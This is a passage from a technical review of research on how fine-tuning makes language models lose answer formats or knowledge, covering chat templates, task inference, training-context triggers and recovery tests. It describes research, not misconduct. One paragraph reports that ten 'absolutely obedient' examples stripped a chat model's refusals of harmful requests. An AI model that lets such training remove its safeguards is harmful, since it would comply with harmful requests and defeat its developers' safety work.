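Suppose the correct answer has four words. A 20-word reply that contains all four has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.33. A four-word reply with only two of the right words has an F1 of 0.5. An adapter that learned to answer briefly could score higher without gaining any knowledge. Pulici and colleagues checked whether answer length distorted their results, but they compared adapters trained on several articles with adapters trained on one, and both gave answers of about ten or eleven words. The check doesn't rule out that shorter answers gave the adapters an advantage over a wordier original model. On the closed-book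 true-or-false questions, adapters from every training condition were right less often than the original model, which also counts against a general gain in knowledge.

The no-context adapters' drop of 0.132 on the fill-in-the-blank test is harder to interpret. The test wrapped each prompt in Llama's chat template, and none of the adapters was trained with that template. The natural adapters still beat the original model by 0.094, so the unfamiliar template could explain the drop only if it affected the no-context adapters much more than the others.

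Pulici and colleagues reran the test on 35 articles without the wrapper, using the training format instead. The adapters left 14 of 105 replies empty, while the original model left none. This looks like a format failure in its own right, because the instruction template was familiar and only the sentence with a gap was new. However, these adapters had all trained with the article, so the rerun provides little evidence about the drop in the no-context condition. It also shows no clear effect of the wrapper. With empty replies counted as zero, the adapters' lead over the original model was 0.057 larger with the wrapper than without it (95 percent confidence interval −0.069 to 0.183). Among items answered under both prompts, the difference was only 0.004. The 35 articles were not a representative sample, because the team picked five of them for having adapters that recalled none of the facts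 in an earlier run.

The no-context adapters fell below the original model, which had not trained on the article in this experiment either. A failure to learn the article's facts can't explain this drop, because adapters that learned no new facts should have matched the original model.

The swapped adapters trained on the same questions and answers as the no-context adapters, plus an article that was irrelevant to the test. Their recall was only 0.028 below the original model's, a difference compatible with zero. Adding irrelevant prose to the training examples seems to have prevented most of the loss.

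This may be because the loss covered the whole text. The adapters trained for 500 steps on batches of 16, so each of the eight examples came up about a thousand times. The articles were roughly 900 to 1,250 tokens long, so in the natural and swapped conditions most of the tokens in the loss were ordinary prose. In the no-context condition, every token belonged to the fixed instruction or to one of eight short questions and answers. That training could have tied the model more tightly to the question-and-answer form. It could also have made the model repeat memorised answers or disturbed facts it had known before.

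The fill-in-the-blank score can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only how much of the correct answer appears in the reply. Extra words don't lower the score, but an empty reply and a wrong fact both score zero. The drop is good evidence that training on questions alone made known facts less available in a new form, but not that the facts were gone. Counting the no-context adapters' empty replies and repeated training answers would be a first step towards deciding between the explanations.

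Leaving the article out of training did surprisingly little harm to the adapters' ability to use one at test time. When the test supplied the article, adapters trained without it scored 0.773, only 0.049 below those trained with it. The adapters' lead over the original model is less informative, because some of it may come from familiarity with the instruction template, which the original model had to use without its own chat markers.

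An unnoticed software setting at first reversed this comparison. By default, Hugging Face's trainer cut training texts to their first 1,024 tokens. Because the article came before the question and answer, this removed every answer from the training examples for 44 percent of the articles. Under that setting, the no-context adapters appeared 0.168 better than the natural ones on the open-book test. A developer who adds long documents to the training data can therefore lose the questions and answers without an error message.

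Including documents in training can hurt performance on bare prompts, even when no text is left out. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found that models trained with more relevant documents did worse on questions that came without any.

### Examples that don't need the user's text

Training data can include text from the user that the model barely needs in order to answer. For example, if a user pastes a card statement and asks what "APR" means, the model can answer from memory without using the statement. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, proposed that examples like this teach chat models to rely less on what the user supplies.

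The researchers started with a retrieval test that hides one sentence, such as a suggestion to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and then asks about it. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models. Most of the tuned versions made more errors than the originals when the prompt used the chat template. Removing the template sharply reduced the errors, in some cases to below the original model's level, so the tuned models had clearly kept the ability to find the sentence.

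To look for a cause, the team measured attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights that add up to 1. In the heads the team examined, the chat template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the opening words of the assistant's reply.

The researchers then manually increased the model's attention to the user's text. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall on the retrieval test rose from 0.921 to 0.938, compared with 0.958 when they removed the template. This recovered a little under half of the loss in that model and about a third in the 7B version. It slightly lowered scores on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic and counting. Reduced attention therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

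The same idea gave them a way to find training examples that depend on the user's text. For the reply $Y_m$ in turn $m$ of a conversation, they defined a context-dependency score:

$$s(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y \in Y_m} \max_{h} \sum_{x \in X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_m} a_h(y, x)$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_m$ are the user's messages so far, and $a_h(y,x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the user's token $x$ when processing the reply token $y$. For each reply token, the formula adds up each head's attention to all of the user's tokens and takes the highest total. It then averages these highest totals over the reply. A score of 0.7 means the head with the highest total gave, on average, 70 percent of its attention to the user's messages. To save computation, the team used only one middle layer of TinyLlama, a small model they had already fine-tuned on conversations.

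With a threshold of 0.6, only 10 percent of the instructions in ShareGPT, a widely used conversation dataset, counted as context-dependent, compared with 18 percent in UltraChat-200K and 23 percent in WizardLM-70K. The researchers added a special indicator token to the user's message in those examples and trained on the full dataset as usual. At test time, they added the token to every prompt. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning for three base models on each of the three datasets, giving nine comparisons per test.

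| Test | Higher with the indicator | Equal | Lower with the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden sentence | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| SQuAD (answers stated in a passage) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| QuAC (more open questions about a passage) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic or counting) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| MT-Bench (general conversation, rated by GPT-4) | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The gains on SQuAD were consistent but small, averaging 1.6 points. On the retrieval test, recall rose most for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, from 0.34 to 0.70. The same model's MT-Bench rating fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, so the token may also have become associated with other features of the examples it marked. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they say is greater when few examples carry the token.

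Both versions trained on the same conversations, so marking the context-dependent examples made the difference. The experiment is weaker evidence that examples answerable from memory caused the original loss, because the team never trained a model without them. A model that gives less weight to the user's text could also plausibly miss a format instruction in it, such as "Reply in the form 'Answer: LETTER'". The experiment did not test this, and scoring on the three question-answering tests accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, whatever its format.

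## Why the wording around a question decides which behaviour appears

The Llama model trained with the Alpaca wording did far better on maths problems in that wording than on the same problems in plain text. One explanation for such gaps is that a prompt rarely settles what kind of text should follow it, so a model has to infer the task from the wording. Fine-tuning may change that inference more easily than it changes how well the model can do each task.

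### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed this account to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. With a sum over separate tasks in place of the paper's integral over "concepts", the formula is

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, T)$$

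Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a reply and $T$ is a task, which includes the expected style and answer format as well as the subject. The first factor is the probability that the prompt belongs to task $T$, and the second is the probability of the reply given that task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses this framework, in which a model learns concepts during pre-training and different prompts evoke them.

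Bayes' rule splits the first factor further:

$$p(T \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid T)\,p(T)}{\sum_{T'} p(x \mid T')\,p(T')}$$

The prior, $p(T)$, is the task's probability before the model reads the prompt, and $p(x \mid T)$ measures how typical the prompt is of that task. Under this account, the model's probabilities come out roughly as if it had done this calculation, but it need not do so explicitly.

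Suppose the only two tasks that matter for the credit-card question are answering a test in the requested form and writing money advice. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the test task, given the prompt | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the advice task, given the prompt | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Chance of "Answer: LETTER" in the test task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
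| Chance of "Answer: LETTER" in the advice task | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overall chance of "Answer: LETTER" | 0.93 | 0.10 |

If 80 percent of the readable answer letters are right both before and after fine-tuning, the test score falls from 74 to 8 percent even though the model has lost none of its ability to do either task.

A change in the prompt can reverse this kind of loss. After fine-tuning, the odds of the test task against money advice are 1 to 9. If a worked example ending in "Answer: C" is ten times as likely in a test as in money advice, adding one to the prompt raises the odds to 10 to 9, and adding two raises them to 100 to 9. The chance of a readable answer rises to 50 percent and then 87 percent. If fine-tuning had instead damaged the model's ability to choose the right letter even in the test task, worked examples of the format would not repair it.

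The true-or-false experiment on mT5 is harder to explain, because the model kept answering "True" or "False" even though each test prompt included a worked example. Fine-tuning may have shifted the odds between tasks so far that one example barely changed them, or it may have changed the replies within every task. The formula's main weakness is that it fits both possibilities. Nobody can observe the tasks directly, so a researcher can attribute almost any result to either factor after the fact. The account is more useful when researchers measure the two factors separately or use it to predict which prompts will bring the old behaviour back.

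### Separating the prior from the ability

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) attempted such a separation in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial text from five random generators, each with its own rules and each standing in for a task. They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one generator and prompted them with increasing numbers of examples from each of the five.

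In a simplified form of their formula, the expected probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{\sum_m P_m^{\,n+1}\rho_m}{\sum_m P_m^{\,n}\rho_m}$$

where $\rho_m$ is the prior for task $m$ and $P_m$ is the probability that task $m$ gives to an example of the kind in the prompt. With no examples, the result depends heavily on the priors. As $n$ grows, the task with the largest $P_m$ dominates, however small its prior, as long as that prior isn't zero. The start of the curve therefore mostly reveals the prior, and the end reveals how well the model knows the task.

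Small amounts of fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards the favoured task but left knowledge of the other tasks largely intact. Larger amounts eroded that knowledge too. The prior shifted abruptly once the amount of fine-tuning data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

This matches Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, where outputs changed long before representations did. However, Arora and colleagues' largest model had about 114 million parameters, and their formula wasn't the only one to fit. On the fine-tuned models, its normalised error was 0.070, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary logistic curve. The formula predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5 percent better than the alternatives did, but that comparison used models before fine-tuning. The split between prior and knowledge therefore depends partly on accepting the Bayesian account.

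### Two opposite predictions

If fine-tuning mainly changes which task a prompt suggests, its effect on a bare test prompt should depend on what that prompt has in common with the training prompts. A simple model that Luo and colleagues used for the early stage of fine-tuning helps to show why. In this model, the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes from a prompt stay fixed, and only the weights that turn features into next-token scores change. The first training signal is the gap between the new data's next-token probabilities and the model's current ones, $\Delta p = p_{\text{ft}} - p_{\text{pre}}$. It follows that a step of size $\eta$ on training prompt $x$ changes the scores for another prompt $x'$ by

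$$\Delta s(x') = \eta\,\Delta p\;\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$$

so the change carries over in proportion to the overlap between the two prompts' features.

As a toy case, let every prompt share one feature of size 1, and let the training prompts also share a feature of size $a$ that represents a distinctive system prompt. Assume that features specific to each question average out. Two training prompts then overlap by $1 + a^2$, while a training prompt and a bare test prompt overlap by 1. The share of the change that reaches the bare prompt is

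$$\frac{1}{1+a^2}$$

If the system prompt's feature is as strong as the common one, half of the change reaches the bare prompt. If it is three times as strong, only a tenth does. When the training data has no system prompt, $a$ is 0 and the full change reaches the bare prompt.

If this account is right, a distinctive context in every training example can confine the new behaviour to that context, so a bare test prompt should still produce the old format. Without such a context, the new behaviour can spread to bare test prompts. For example, if every household-money text had followed the system prompt "You advise students about money", the model would be more likely to write "Answer: B" when that prompt was missing. This would not protect the format in a test that used the same system prompt.

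### When the training context becomes a trigger

A learned behaviour is *conditionalized* on a pattern if the model shows it much more strongly when the pattern is present than across varied prompts without it. Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 instructions whose replies displayed two traits at once, such as writing in French and being playful. In some versions, every training prompt began with the same irrelevant statement. That statement became a trigger for the traits, some of which weakened or disappeared when the tests replaced it with a neutral prefix, and both of which disappeared when the tests used no prefix.

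The effect did not appear in another setup, where the models learned to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. An irrelevant system prompt didn't confine either trait, and both appeared more strongly in general conversation than they did without the prompt. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

Special tokens can also become part of the trigger. A developer might vary the words of the system prompt to avoid tying the behaviour to one phrase, but the special tokens around the prompt stay the same. If the test leaves out the system prompt, those tokens disappear too, and the behaviour can weaken. Inoculation prompting deliberately ties unwanted traits to the training prompt to keep them out of normal use, and researchers have seen similar dependence on the training prompt in models trained on harmful medical advice.

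### The same data with and without a chat template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) provide a test of both predictions in *The Price of Format*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on a broad instruction dataset, once with the full chat template and once with the instructions alone. They then tested the template-trained version with and without the template. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Trained and tested with template | Trained with template, tested bare | Trained and tested bare |
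|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| WebQuestions (short factual answers) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| HumanEval (completing code) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |

Removing the template at test time cut the template-trained model's score by 39 percent on GSM8K and 47 percent on IFEval, but left its MMLU score unchanged. Yun and colleagues conclude that matching the training format matters for tests that depend on structure but has little effect on tests of knowledge. An MMLU score based on the probabilities of the options would also not show whether the model had lost the answer format.

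On five of the six tests, the template-trained model's score on bare prompts was closer to the base model's score than to its own score with the template, whether training had helped or hurt. The exception was MMLU, where the score dropped by about 5 points with or without the template. Much of what the model learned seems to have been confined to prompts that used the template, consistent with the first prediction.

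The second prediction also has support. On bare maths prompts, the version trained on bare instructions scored 43.6 percent, against 23.9 percent for the template-trained version, because the new behaviour appeared there. The same behaviour was harmful on HumanEval, which asks the model to complete a program from its opening, a task close to what a base model does anyway. On bare HumanEval prompts, the template-trained version scored slightly above the base model, while the version trained on bare instructions scored half as high as the base model. It may have answered the code as if it were a message instead of continuing it, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

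The WebQuestions result fits less well. Training with the template sharply lowered the score when the template was present, so training without it should have lowered the score on bare prompts, but it barely did. The dataset was also broad, not narrow, and the scores don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. Even so, this is one of the few experiments that train on the same material with and without role markers and then test on the same bare prompts.

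Narrow training can change a model's behaviour well outside the subject it was trained on. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6 percent of non-food queries before training on nutrition data and 10.7 percent afterwards. A non-food query may resemble the training prompts in everything but subject, and its wording would then still point strongly to the nutrition task.

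### Which parts of the template matter

Yun and colleagues also looked at which parts of a chat template affect a model's replies, but they measured variety instead of format. They gave five instruction-tuned models nine kinds of open-ended request, such as completing a story or recommending books. In 41 of the 45 pairings of model and request type, the replies were more varied without the template. When the researchers asked for random news 1,024 times, they got mostly science stories with the template and a broad mix without it.

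The researchers then changed the template in steps. Replacing its special tokens with meaningless strings or with the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored only a little variety. Removing the dialogue layout had the largest effect. Models therefore seem to respond to the general shape of a conversation as well as to the exact markers. Evaluators can change the replies by adding role markers around a bare prompt or leaving them out.

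Some earlier evidence suggests that an explicit instruction can make up for an unfamiliar format. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and several pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, then tested them with three kinds of prompt, which used the training format, written instructions, or only the raw input and output. The fully pre-trained models did about as well with instructions as with the training format, and worst with the raw text. Matching the training format was crucial for the early checkpoints. These results are consistent with pre-training teaching a model to infer the task from an instruction, though every test prompt also included four worked examples.

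In an older experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose chess moves, presenting the game so far either as one block of standard notation or as alternating user and assistant messages. Before fine-tuning, small changes to the system prompt greatly changed the rate of illegal moves. Fine-tuning removed most of that variation, but the models that received alternating messages still made more illegal moves than those that received a single block. The alternating layout apparently kept the model from using its full chess ability, even after training in that layout. Critics pointed out that the training may have been too light to settle the question, since OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used a small adapter.

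### Cues that developers didn't intend

A fixed prefix is easy to find in a dataset, but other cues are much less obvious. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 whose developers released its training data. That data combines many datasets, or "chunks", each written for a particular purpose and with its own typical wording. When one style of prompt appears mostly in one chunk, a model can learn to produce that chunk's behaviour whenever a prompt has that style.

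For example, about 85 percent of the uses of "elucidate" came from a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal vocabulary with unrequested code. In another case, more than 100,000 maths examples had a two-part layout, and 93 percent of prompts with that layout had a reply ending in a phrase that expressed hope that the answer was correct, which the model copied. When Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of examples with and without the phrase, how often the models used it changed with the mixture. The models seem to have learned roughly how often the phrase goes with the layout, as the task-inference account would predict.

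One experiment produced a failure similar to the one in the credit-card example. Tülu 3's training data included information-extraction tasks that used phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and usually required a yes or no. Researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench in this style without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's replies shrank by 70 percent on average, often to a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The length and accuracy of Qwen2-7B's answers changed only slightly. Qwen2-7B had different training, so the rewriting probably didn't make the questions much harder. The new wording made Tülu 3's answers shorter, which left less room for working through the problem.

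To test whether the training data caused such habits, Murray and colleagues focused on about 250 training examples in which the reply rejects a false claim about an invention. In one, a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply is that he didn't. Tülu 3 had also rejected true claims, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The team retrained the model several times, varying the number of these examples and of similar questions about real inventions. Removing the rejections or adding correct answers about real inventions reduced the false denials. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims.

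Several learned associations of this kind appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, although the smallest version followed them most consistently. Later training with reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was also sensitive to wording. It answered "No" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of the trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Its training data isn't public, so the cause is unknown.

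### Missing context as a cue

The results on the invention questions also suggest a change to the second prediction. In training, each of these questions appeared with nothing before it. When Murray and colleagues added earlier exchanges to the test prompt, Tülu 3 denied true claims less often. Examples of correct answers helped most, but unrelated exchanges helped too. Even after ten examples of the model rejecting claims, it denied true claims less often than when given the question alone.

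Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the habit for this kind of question when it appeared alone, but not when it came with context. If so, the absence of context was part of the cue. The toy calculation above left out this possibility because it had no feature for bare prompts. If a model can recognise a bare prompt, behaviour learned from a context-stripped subset should be strongest on bare prompts and weaker in ordinary conversation.

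Both versions of the prediction imply the same risk of format failure when a test omits the usual context. Restoring that context should make little difference if the behaviour has spread everywhere, but it should bring back the old format at least in part if the behaviour depends on a prompt without it. In the second case, developers who test a fine-tuned model only with its normal system prompt could miss a format failure, while a benchmark without that prompt could exaggerate how often users would see it.

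Murray and colleagues also found that Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced unwanted behaviour in its Claude models. This is weaker evidence for the effect of context alone, because those prompts also contain detailed instructions on how to behave.

### What a role marker can call up

A single role marker can be enough to evoke the training data. Cassano, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings*, tested 23 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different task. They gave the model only the chat template, ending at the marker that opens the user's turn, and measured the probability of the first token of each adapter's training prompt.

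| Adapter | First token of its training prompt | Probability without the adapter | Probability with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Answer" | 0.0011 | 1.0000 |
| BoolQ | "Read" | 0.0015 | 0.9995 |
| PAWS-Wiki | "Given" | 0.0365 | 0.9999 |
| ARC-Challenge | "Given" | 0.0365 | 0.1028 |

Across all 23 adapters, the token's median probability rose from 0.0365 to 0.9999. The original model never ranked the token first, but 20 of the adapted models did. The effect could be much smaller, as it was with ARC-Challenge. With a related method, the team recovered whole training instructions word for word from adapters for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

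The models had learned to predict the prompts they trained on, which suggests that the loss covered the prompts as well as the replies.

The probe shows how strongly a marker can point to the training task before any question arrives, but it doesn't measure how the model answers a question. In the task-inference formula, the question is also evidence. A question about credit-card debt would be very unlikely in the TriviaQA adapter's fixed prompt, and that could outweigh even a strong prior. Cassano and colleagues' main experiments show that adapters can sometimes handle prompts from another dataset. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a routing program sent every question from SQuAD's first version to an adapter trained on the second, which scored 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the correct adapter. However, the two datasets have similar questions and answers. To connect the probe with format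 failure, researchers would need to give each adapter an unrelated question and measure the probability that its reply begins in the required format.

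## Telling a lost format from lost knowledge

Researchers try to restore the old performance without supplying the missing knowledge to tell spurious forgetting from a real loss of knowledge. In the credit-card example, an evaluator could briefly train the advice model on ten geography questions, all answered in the form "Answer: LETTER". If the model then scores well on multiple-choice questions about money, it must have kept what it knew about money, because the geography examples contained nothing about it.

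The evaluator has to allow for guessing, because on four-option questions a model that regained the format but not the knowledge would still get about 25 percent right. As a control, the evaluator can give the same ten examples to a model that never had the knowledge and measure how far its score rises. If the fine-tuned model recovers to well above the control's score, that shows the knowledge survived. A failed recovery is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or a different treatment might have worked.

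### Retraining the model

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented facts so that they knew exactly what their model had learned. They pre-trained it on statements about 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, then fine-tuned it on questions about the same people until its accuracy was nearly 100 percent. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

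To test whether the old facts were gone, researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps returned to nearly 100 percent accuracy, and the copy from the end of training reached 96 percent. One fictional person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining couldn't have supplied the tested answers. The score after retraining required the whole answer to match, while the score before it counted only the first token, so the comparison probably understates the recovery.

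Half of the old questions is a lot of data, so the experiment shows that the facts survived but not that they were easy to recover. Old and new questions asked for the same kinds of attribute, so the model probably still gave readable answers with the wrong names and dates, and the drop may not have been a format failure. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task, which is broader than answer format. A readable wrong answer can therefore also be spurious forgetting, so counting unreadable replies can't replace a recovery test.

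Changes in the weights may help explain why the damage was so fast and reversible. The first 150 training steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps mostly undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in a clearly different space, especially in the lowest layers.

Far fewer examples were enough to restore refusals in a test of safety training. Zheng and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an "absolutely obedient" identity, and its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100 percent to zero. They then trained it on ten harmful requests with refusals that the original model had written, and the rate returned to about 99 percent. Ten refusals can't contain everything that safety training teaches, so the recovery suggests that some of that training survived.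 But the ten examples may have taught the model a general habit of refusing, which it can learn from a few examples, unlike birthdays. A model that refused every request would also pass this test. Testing a control model without safety training would help show how much the ten examples taught.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on eight tasks in a row, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones, even without any examples from the earlier task. The rebound suggests that the ability had survived, but real tasks can overlap, so the later ones may have retaught part of it.

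Other researchers have retrained models specifically to restore the format. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes a small language model that tended to stick to particular answer letters after a change to its architecture. It was retrained on 6,250 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in four different orders, and 6,000 poetry and translation questions, none of which overlapped with the benchmarks. Its score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, rose by 12.48 points. The paper presents this gain as strong evidence that most of the relevant knowledge had survived, but "not as proof of zero knowledge loss". A recovery test can't explain any part of the drop that it doesn't reverse.

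### From pseudo to actual forgetting

Spurious forgetting may turn into real loss if training continues. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models for ten passes through instruction datasets. At successive stages, they tried to restore the models by training them on about 40,000 passages of web text similar to their pre-training data. They chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well, so that the text would bring back old patterns without adding much knowledge.

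After this treatment, the models again predicted other web passages about as well as the original did. Models from the early passes also regained or exceeded the original's scores on MMLU and ARC, while those from the later passes improved but stayed clearly below them. Zhang and colleagues call the early stage "pseudo forgetting", which means much the same as spurious forgetting, and the later stage "actual forgetting".

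The evidence for the later stage is weaker because it depends on a failed recovery. Predicting web text well again doesn't guarantee that a model can reach all its stored knowledge through a multiple-choice question. The models' confidence in their answers also kept rising during training, which could have lowered their scores in other ways. The differences were small too, with all plotted MMLU scores between about 41 and 47 percent. Still, the order of events matches the experiments of Luo and colleagues and of Arora and colleagues.

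### Changing the input instead of the weights

Any retraining might teach the model something new. A test that changes only the input avoids this problem, though the new input can still give away the answer.

One such test is a prefill, which supplies the start of a reply for the model to continue. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* to test models trained on several tasks in sequence. Some of the failures were plainly failures of format. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, a model replied "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a later training task.

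The researchers gave the models the first part of a correct explanation and let them finish it. With enough of the explanation, all four models returned to their earlier performance, but the amount they needed varied.

| Model | Share of the explanation needed to restore both sentence-comparison tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 40% |
| Llama2-7B | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 80% |

Sun and colleagues checked the explanations and found that only the first 20 percent of an explanation was free of information about the answer. When given only that part, the 7B and 13B models recovered partially. They recovered fully only with longer text that may have helped them solve the problem, and Sun and colleagues accept that this result alone can't rule out real forgetting.

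They then searched by computer for a meaningless string of tokens to add to each prompt, with a separate string for every question. For each task, they used 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly afterwards. With the added strings, the models got about 90 percent of them right. The strings contained no readable information, but the search used either the correct answer or the opening of a suitable explanation as its target. Recovery is easier on a task with only a few possible labels, because almost any string that disturbs the reply could turn a wrong label into the right one. An equally long search for strings that produce a wrong label would show how much of the recovery came from the model's knowledge and how much from the search.

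A simpler change is to ask the same question in another format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to reason in Greek and reports a 3.0-point fall in commonsense accuracy that appeared in all 12 fine-tuned versions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the fall, which had looked like ordinary forgetting, became a gain of 1.7 points.

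Some drops in score reflect both lost format and lost ability. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers trained a model on 30 facts in sequence, and its score on grade-school maths problems fell by 38 points. They attribute 24 points to missing answer markers and 14 to weaker reasoning. The layout of the question also affected recall of newly learned facts. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 78 percent of rephrased questions correctly in the plain question-and-answer layout used for training, but only 30 percent through its chat template. Testing only through the chat template would have greatly underestimated what the model had learned.

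Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives to the answer options can also reveal stored knowledge. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, MMLU scores measured this way barely changed after fine-tuning, while the same models' scores on four tests that required written replies fell by 35 points on average. This suggests that much of the models' knowledge survived, but the tests also differ in content. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, while the other four cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Scoring the same questions both ways would be a cleaner comparison. Even then, a high probability on the right option would show only that the model can recognise the answer, not that it can recall it without the options or work it out in writing.

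### Old facts that return on their own

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model can regain old facts while training only on new ones. They pre-trained a small model on two sets of 2,000 fictional people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, giving the people in A one half of the cities, for example, and the people in B the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

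Recall of the facts about A collapsed to 12 percent, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. Recall of B was mostly unaffected. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly without collapsing.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86 percent of the facts about A, so it had not confused those facts with one another. But it now ranked answers from B's half above those from A's half.

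#### Why the old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model that links a key, which represents the subject of a fact, to a value, which is the answer. The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a component that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random component specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Both components have length 1. The random parts are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between any two keys, $k_i^\top k_j$, is close to $\alpha$.

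A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1k_i$. The model then normalizes this state, meaning that it rescales it to a fixed length, and a second layer turns the result into scores for the possible answers. Training on $n$ new facts moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

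Here $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average over all the new facts. Each new fact shifts an old fact's hidden state in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' keys. Since all the overlaps are about $\alpha$, every old hidden state moves in the same direction at about the same speed.

The data determine that direction. At first, the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers. All the correct answers lie in B's half, so the average correction raises that half as a whole. This shift pushes the facts about A below the answers in B's half but leaves their order within A's half almost unchanged.

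The shift happens quickly because all the new facts contribute to it. Their common error affects every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while each fact's own error affects its own state with weight $1/n$. In the basic simulation, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, the weight on the common error is 64 times the weight on each fact's own error. The toy gradient calculation for true-or-false answers gave a similar result.

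#### Why recall recovers and then erodes

Palit and colleagues removed the conditions for this pattern one at a time.

| Condition | Result without it |
|---|---|
| The keys share a component | The collapse slows until only gradual forgetting remains |
| The new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary | Only gradual forgetting remains |
| The model normalizes its hidden states | The old facts collapse and never recover |

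Normalization matters because it fixes the total length of the hidden state. As the common shift grows, the part that identifies a particular fact shrinks. Let $s$ be the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the length of the fact-specific part and $d$ the number of dimensions. With some simplifying assumptions, the shift changes at the rate

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

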